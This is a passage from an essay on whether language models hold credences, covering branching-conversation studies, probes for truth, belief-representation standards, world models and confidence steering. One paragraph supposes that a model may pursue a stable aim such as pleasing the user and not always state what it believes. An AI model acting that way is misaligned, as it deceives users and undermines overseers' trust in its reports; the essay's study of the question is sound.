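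Shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for the same case. For example, suppose a model produces two pieces of reasoning about rain in Bergen equally often. After the first, it states 40% or 60% equally often, and after the second, it states 60% or 80% equally often. The averages are 50% and 70%, each 10 points from the overall average of 60%, so the difference between the two pieces contributes a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. Each answer is also 10 points from the average for its own piece of reasoning, which contributes another 0.01. The reasoning therefore explains half of the total variance of 0.02.

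In a second version, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They then predicted a model's decisions from its answers about probability, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning, though answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value.

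This is evidence that z measures more than how ill a patient looks. The patient's details were the same in every branch, so they can't explain why answers that followed the same reasoning agreed more closely. Something that developed during the conversation affected both the stated probabilities and the decisions. It could have been the written reasoning rather than an internal state, because the model could read the reasoning that each branch started from. Some of that reasoning may have included a number, even though the researchers didn't ask for one at that stage.

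The results suggest a compromise on whether the network or the individual conversation holds the credence. Conversations with the same network have much in common, as we would expect if training gave the network much of what it knows about kidney disease. This helps explain the study's main result, because a single z could not have predicted answers from 16 separate conversations if each had formed an unrelated opinion. But conversations also diverge as they proceed, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that ascribing beliefs to individual conversations will sometimes be useful. Even then, about half of the variation remains among runs that share everything up to the point where the conversation branches, either because they report the same credence with some noise or because each run reaches its own view while it writes its answer.

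The experiment didn't vary the character or include the two GPT-5.6 models. A researcher could extend it by asking a network the 16 questions twice, once while it plays the assistant and once while it plays Aura. If one z for each patient predicted both sets of answers, the two characters would share their credences about kidney disease, however much their aims differed.

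## Evidence from inside the model

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden value from a model's answers without checking whether anything in the network corresponds to it. Whether they needed to check depends on what a credence is. If having a credence only means behaving in certain ways, then a model that behaves in those ways has one, and they didn't need to look inside the network.

### Whether behaviour could be enough

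In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, and anyone with those tendencies would be an extravert, whatever their brain was like. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste when she wears them. Schwitzgebel calls this view superficialism. Its purely behavioural version implies that even a solid piece of balsa wood would have the belief if it always acted just like a person who has it.

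One of his arguments is practical. We ask what people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and conclude. If aliens with very different brains joined our society, we could say that they "schmelieve" things and keep the word "believe" for ourselves. But we would soon want a word for what the two states have in common, and that word would be more useful.

Schwitzgebel's own version includes conscious experiences among the tendencies, so he thinks behaviour alone is enough only for what he calls belief*, which is belief without a commitment to consciousness. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, uses it when answering other questions, rarely contradicts it, and gives it up only in response to new evidence. He thought models in early 2025 met this standard for common knowledge but not in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet,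 for example, contradicted itself about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

The usual counterexample to behavioural accounts is a giant lookup table that lists every possible conversation up to a certain length, each with the reply a careful forecaster would give next. A program using this table would state coherent probabilities, raise its probability of rain when a user described black clouds, and buy tickets at matching prices. It would pass every behavioural test, although all it does is find the right row. Nobody could build it, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, conversations of 100 words alone would need 10,000^100 = 10^400 rows, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A superficialist could reply that our intuitions about impossible objects are unreliable, but Schwitzgebel's case also relies partly on intuitions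 about imaginary creatures.

A functionalist looks for states that cause behaviour. The table has no state about rain that causes both the stated probability and the ticket price, because each comes from its own row. If someone changed "70%" to "20%" in one row, the program would still pay 70p for the ticket. When a person becomes less confident of rain, both answers change. So a researcher can look inside a model for a state that several answers depend on, change it, and see whether all the answers change.

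A model that imitates someone with credences is a harder case, because it may well have such a state. An actor who has studied a forecaster's notebooks has to keep track of her opinion to answer as she would, so something in his mind represents a 70% probability of rain and causes his answers, even if he has looked out of the window and knows that it is pouring. His answers in the role won't reveal that his own belief differs from hers. Internal evidence might reveal such a difference in a model, if the network represents what the forecaster thinks separately from what is likely.

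We seldom need internal evidence about other people. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* attributes this to how much we already know about human minds, including the effects of poor attention or motivation. This knowledge rules out most of the strange ways someone might produce the right answers. We know much less about the strategies a language model learns in training, so more of them could explain its behaviour.

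### How probes work and why they failed

As a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a separate and much simpler program that takes one of these lists and guesses something about the sentence, such as whether it is true. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

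p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

With two activations, 2 and 1, and weights of 1 and −0.5, the score is 1.5 and p is 0.82. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the network's state lies along it. Researchers find the weights by labelling sentences true or false and training the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained slightly more complex probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject it had not seen in training, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model with 33 billion parameters, and also tested the probes on simple negations, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit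 the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges in the table cover probes on three of the network's later layers.

| Statements in the test | Statements in the probe's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other subjects, without negations | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other subjects, without negations | 37–41% |
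| Negated scientific facts | All subjects, plus negated statements about companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other subjects, without negations | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | Other subjects, without negations | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | All subjects, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated fact exactly when it was wrong about the original, so it would score below 20%. The probes scored around 40%, which suggests that they partly ignored the word. Even after training on the original statements and on negations from another subject, the probes did only a little better than guessing.

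The probes had apparently found something that goes along with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise the grass and sand, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann think the problem is worse for truth, because researchers can label only sentences whose truth is clear and undisputed. Among such sentences, truth nearly coincides with being widely believed, appearing in textbooks or being easy to check online. Training on more negations would improve the probes, but researchers can't remove all these coincidences without including sentences they don't know how to label.

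The other method they tested, Contrast-Consistent Search, comes from a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues and needs no labels. The probe gives one number, p, to a statement and another, q, to its negation. Training then reduces

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term penalises the probe if its two numbers don't add up to 1, and the second stops it from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy of over 80% on many sets of questions. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes scored between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest score possible with this method. On the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

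Training on more elaborate logical rules wouldn't fully solve the problem, because properties other than truth obey them too. For example, the probability that a claim is both true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, always equals 1.

Even an accurate probe might not measure credences. Contrast-Consistent Search clearly doesn't, because training pushes its probe to extremes however unsure the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001. A probe trained on labels may turn a network's activations into accurate probabilities that the network never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can forecast well by reversing everything he says, but her forecasts aren't his opinions, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares.

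### Four conditions for a representation of belief

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed the four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | A representation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things we expect the model to know | A signal for the word "not", which gives a statement and its negation opposite values but is right only half the time |
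| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, covers combinations of claims, and survives rephrasing | A signal that gives "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" the same low value |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | A signal whose high values mean "true" for claims about cities and "false" for claims about numbers |
| Use | The network relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write | A signal that a probe can read but that has no effect on the network's output |

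There is already some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that better techniques might find a more complex pattern that still works across subjects. They require uniformity partly because a representation that we had to look for in a new place for every sentence would be of little use.

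Accuracy is the most debatable of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because beliefs should help explain why models perform well, and because it is easier to check whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable. These are good reasons to start the search with accuracy, but less convincing reasons to make it part of what a belief is. A model trained only on medieval astronomy might have firm beliefs about the sun, nearly all of them false. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness might be a better standard for models trained on unusual text.

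A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing what the model does. If a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry, but recommends a newspaper after the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it was probably using that representation. But researchers can't generally predict what a belief should make a model do unless they know its aims. An honest adviser and a liar can both use the same true belief, but they will write different things. Researchers who examine the network therefore still have to separate belief from desire.

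Decision theorists can pay a person for accurate forecasts, and they share an evolutionary history and much of a culture with her. They don't have that common ground with a language model, and they don't know what would work as a reward for it. But they can read every number in the network, change any of them, and start each test from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but they look inside models because the best evidence about them is there. In 2024, they could still say that models don't plan over long periods, which is harder to say of the programs that now write and test software over many steps.

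### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations of the world. They consider five conditions from the main theories of representation: an inner representation should carry information about something, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They conclude that models meet all five, with training taking the place of natural selection.

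Their main example is a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This result alone could be misleading, since a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. So the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board. In another version of the experiment, they left a quarter of the possible openings out of the training data, and the network played equally well from those openings.

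In a 2024 experiment, Shai and colleagues found something closer to credence. They trained networks to predict symbols from a process with hidden states. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in state X or state Y, and prints "a" with probability 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y. After seeing an "a", an ideal predictor gives X a probability of 0.8. The arrangement of the networks' activations matched the arrangement of such probabilities, even when the correct pattern was very complicated. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the activations in effect represent the network's credences about the hidden state. These networks seem to have something that responds to evidence as a credence should. But they learned artificial sequences and only predicted symbols, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot has similar states about rain, or that such states guide choices between bets.

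Sceptics object that a model trained only on text has no contact with what the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and that a barometer can represent a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause its reading. They add that many models now process images too. Sceptics also object that models have memorised their answers, which would make them more like the lookup table. In one experiment, a network learning a kind of addition first memorised all the sums in its training data and did badly on others, but with further training it learned a general method and stopped relying on the memorised answers. This doesn't rule out memorisation elsewhere. Later work suggested that the Othello network chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this makes its behaviour look less like the pursuit of a goal.

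Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Programs that plan, write and debug software seem to have goals, but users set those goals, and each session begins without any memory of the last. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation may contain a different agent, or that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second suggestion is hard to test from a model's answers, because almost any inconsistency could be a lie. It would be easier to test if researchers could find the belief inside the network and see how it affects what the model does.

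### Changing a network's confidence

Researchers can steer a model by taking its average activations in cases where it is confident, subtracting the average from cases where it isn't, and adding a multiple of the difference to its activations as it runs. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised and lowered models' stated confidence on mathematics and general knowledge questions, roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The models were only rating their confidence, not solving the problems, so the steering might affect only the rating.

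*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* suggests that the network assesses its answer before it has to write a rating. The researchers corrupted the part of the network's input that contained the answer, which disrupted its confidence, and then restored the original activations one position at a time. Restoring a state that forms just after the answer brought back part of the original confidence, but restoring the next position did not.

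Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence also affects a decision. Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. To find a direction for confidence, the researchers compared 25 questions on which the model clearly preferred an answer to abstaining (average probabilities of 0.64 and 0.12) with 25 on which it was nearly indifferent (0.29 and 0.27). The model abstained less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence.

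The direction therefore affects the decision, but it could do so by making the model less inclined to choose the fifth option, because the researchers defined confidence partly by how little the model favoured abstaining. From a statistical analysis, they attribute most of the effect to probability moving from that option to the four answers, rather than to a change in how the model uses its confidence. But the model abstains when the fifth option is the most probable, so this shift is almost the same as making it abstain less.

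*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) avoids this problem. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. They later saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Steering Gemma 4 31B along a direction associated with stated confidence in the first stage changed its decisions in the second. This is better evidence that one internal state affects both a report and a choice.

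Kumaran also tested four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o. He measured how often next-token probability and stated confidence were each higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. Next-token probability scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and confidence stated on a ten-step scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. But stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, by between 0.05 and 0.26 on the same measure. When he removed everything that stated confidence shared with next-token probability, the remainder still predicted the model's decisions but barely predicted whether its answers were right. Inside the two Gemma models, the signals for the later decision and for correctness lay in nearly perpendicular directions. He concludes that stated confidence expresses a readiness to commit to an answer more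 than an estimate that it is correct.

Stated confidence could still be a credence despite this. Suppose a woman overrates her knowledge of birds. She states high confidence in her answers and stands by them, so her excess confidence predicts what she does but not whether she is right. It is still part of her credence. A functionalist should expect credences to predict an agent's choices better than they predict the truth. Kumaran's results are more of a problem for the idea that a single quantity fills the whole role of a credence, because the model's next-token probabilities contain information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out.

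Beliefs about other players seem to have a weaker effect on choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports experiments that steered models' representations of their opponents' strategies in repeated games. The models' own strategies moved towards the intended ones in around 70% of trials. In The Chameleon, a game about a secret word, steering worked no better than chance, perhaps because the researchers had not found a good steering direction.

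### What would identify a credence

These experiments mostly concern a model's confidence in its own answers. To find a credence in rain, a researcher would have to separate it from a general readiness to commit and from whatever controls the wording of reports. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of rain in Bergen, and she finds an internal quantity she can edit to raise the stated probability to 80%. She then offers the model betting tickets that pay £1 if they win, in conversations that don't mention probabilities. The edit could have changed the model's credence in rain, its general readiness to commit, or only the wording of its reports. If the model values money equally in wet and dry weather, these three explanations predict different prices for the tickets.

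| | Before the edit | She changed a credence in rain | She changed only the report | She changed a readiness to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of rain | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Highest price for a ticket on rain | 60p | 80p | 60p | 80p |
| Highest price for a ticket on no rain | 40p | 20p | 40p | 60p |

The ticket on no rain matters more because a model that had merely become bolder would pay more for both tickets. She could also raise the penalty for a mistake without editing anything. A readiness to commit should then fall, but a credence in rain should stay the same even though the model acts more cautiously.

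The edit should affect other answers only as far as they depend on rain. If the model gives a 25% chance of heavy rain on a rainy day, its overall probability of heavy rain should rise from 15% to 20%, and its forecast for Cairo shouldn't change. Without any editing, the quantity should also rise when the model reads about black clouds, and it should match the chance of rain stated by a reliable source. She can then let the model read about the clouds while holding the quantity at its earlier value. If evidence influences the model's answers through this quantity, the reports and prices should hardly change.

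*Representation Without Control* (2026) uses a similar sequence of tests to study whether models gamble differently after a gain or loss that is still only on paper. It first checks whether the wording affects the wagers, then whether the network represents the difference, and finally whether steering that representation changes the wagers. An experiment on credence would also need all three stages, repeated across many topics and with the model in different roles. If the represented quantity changed whenever the model started to play a more pessimistic forecaster, it would represent that character's opinion, as with the actor.

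A quantity that passed all these tests would play the role of a credence about as well as a functionalist could ask, and the lookup table has nothing that could pass them. Failing to find such a quantity would be less conclusive, because a network might spread its estimate of rain over many activations and store its estimates differently for different subjects, so that no simple probe could read them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model that tracked the truth in this piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.
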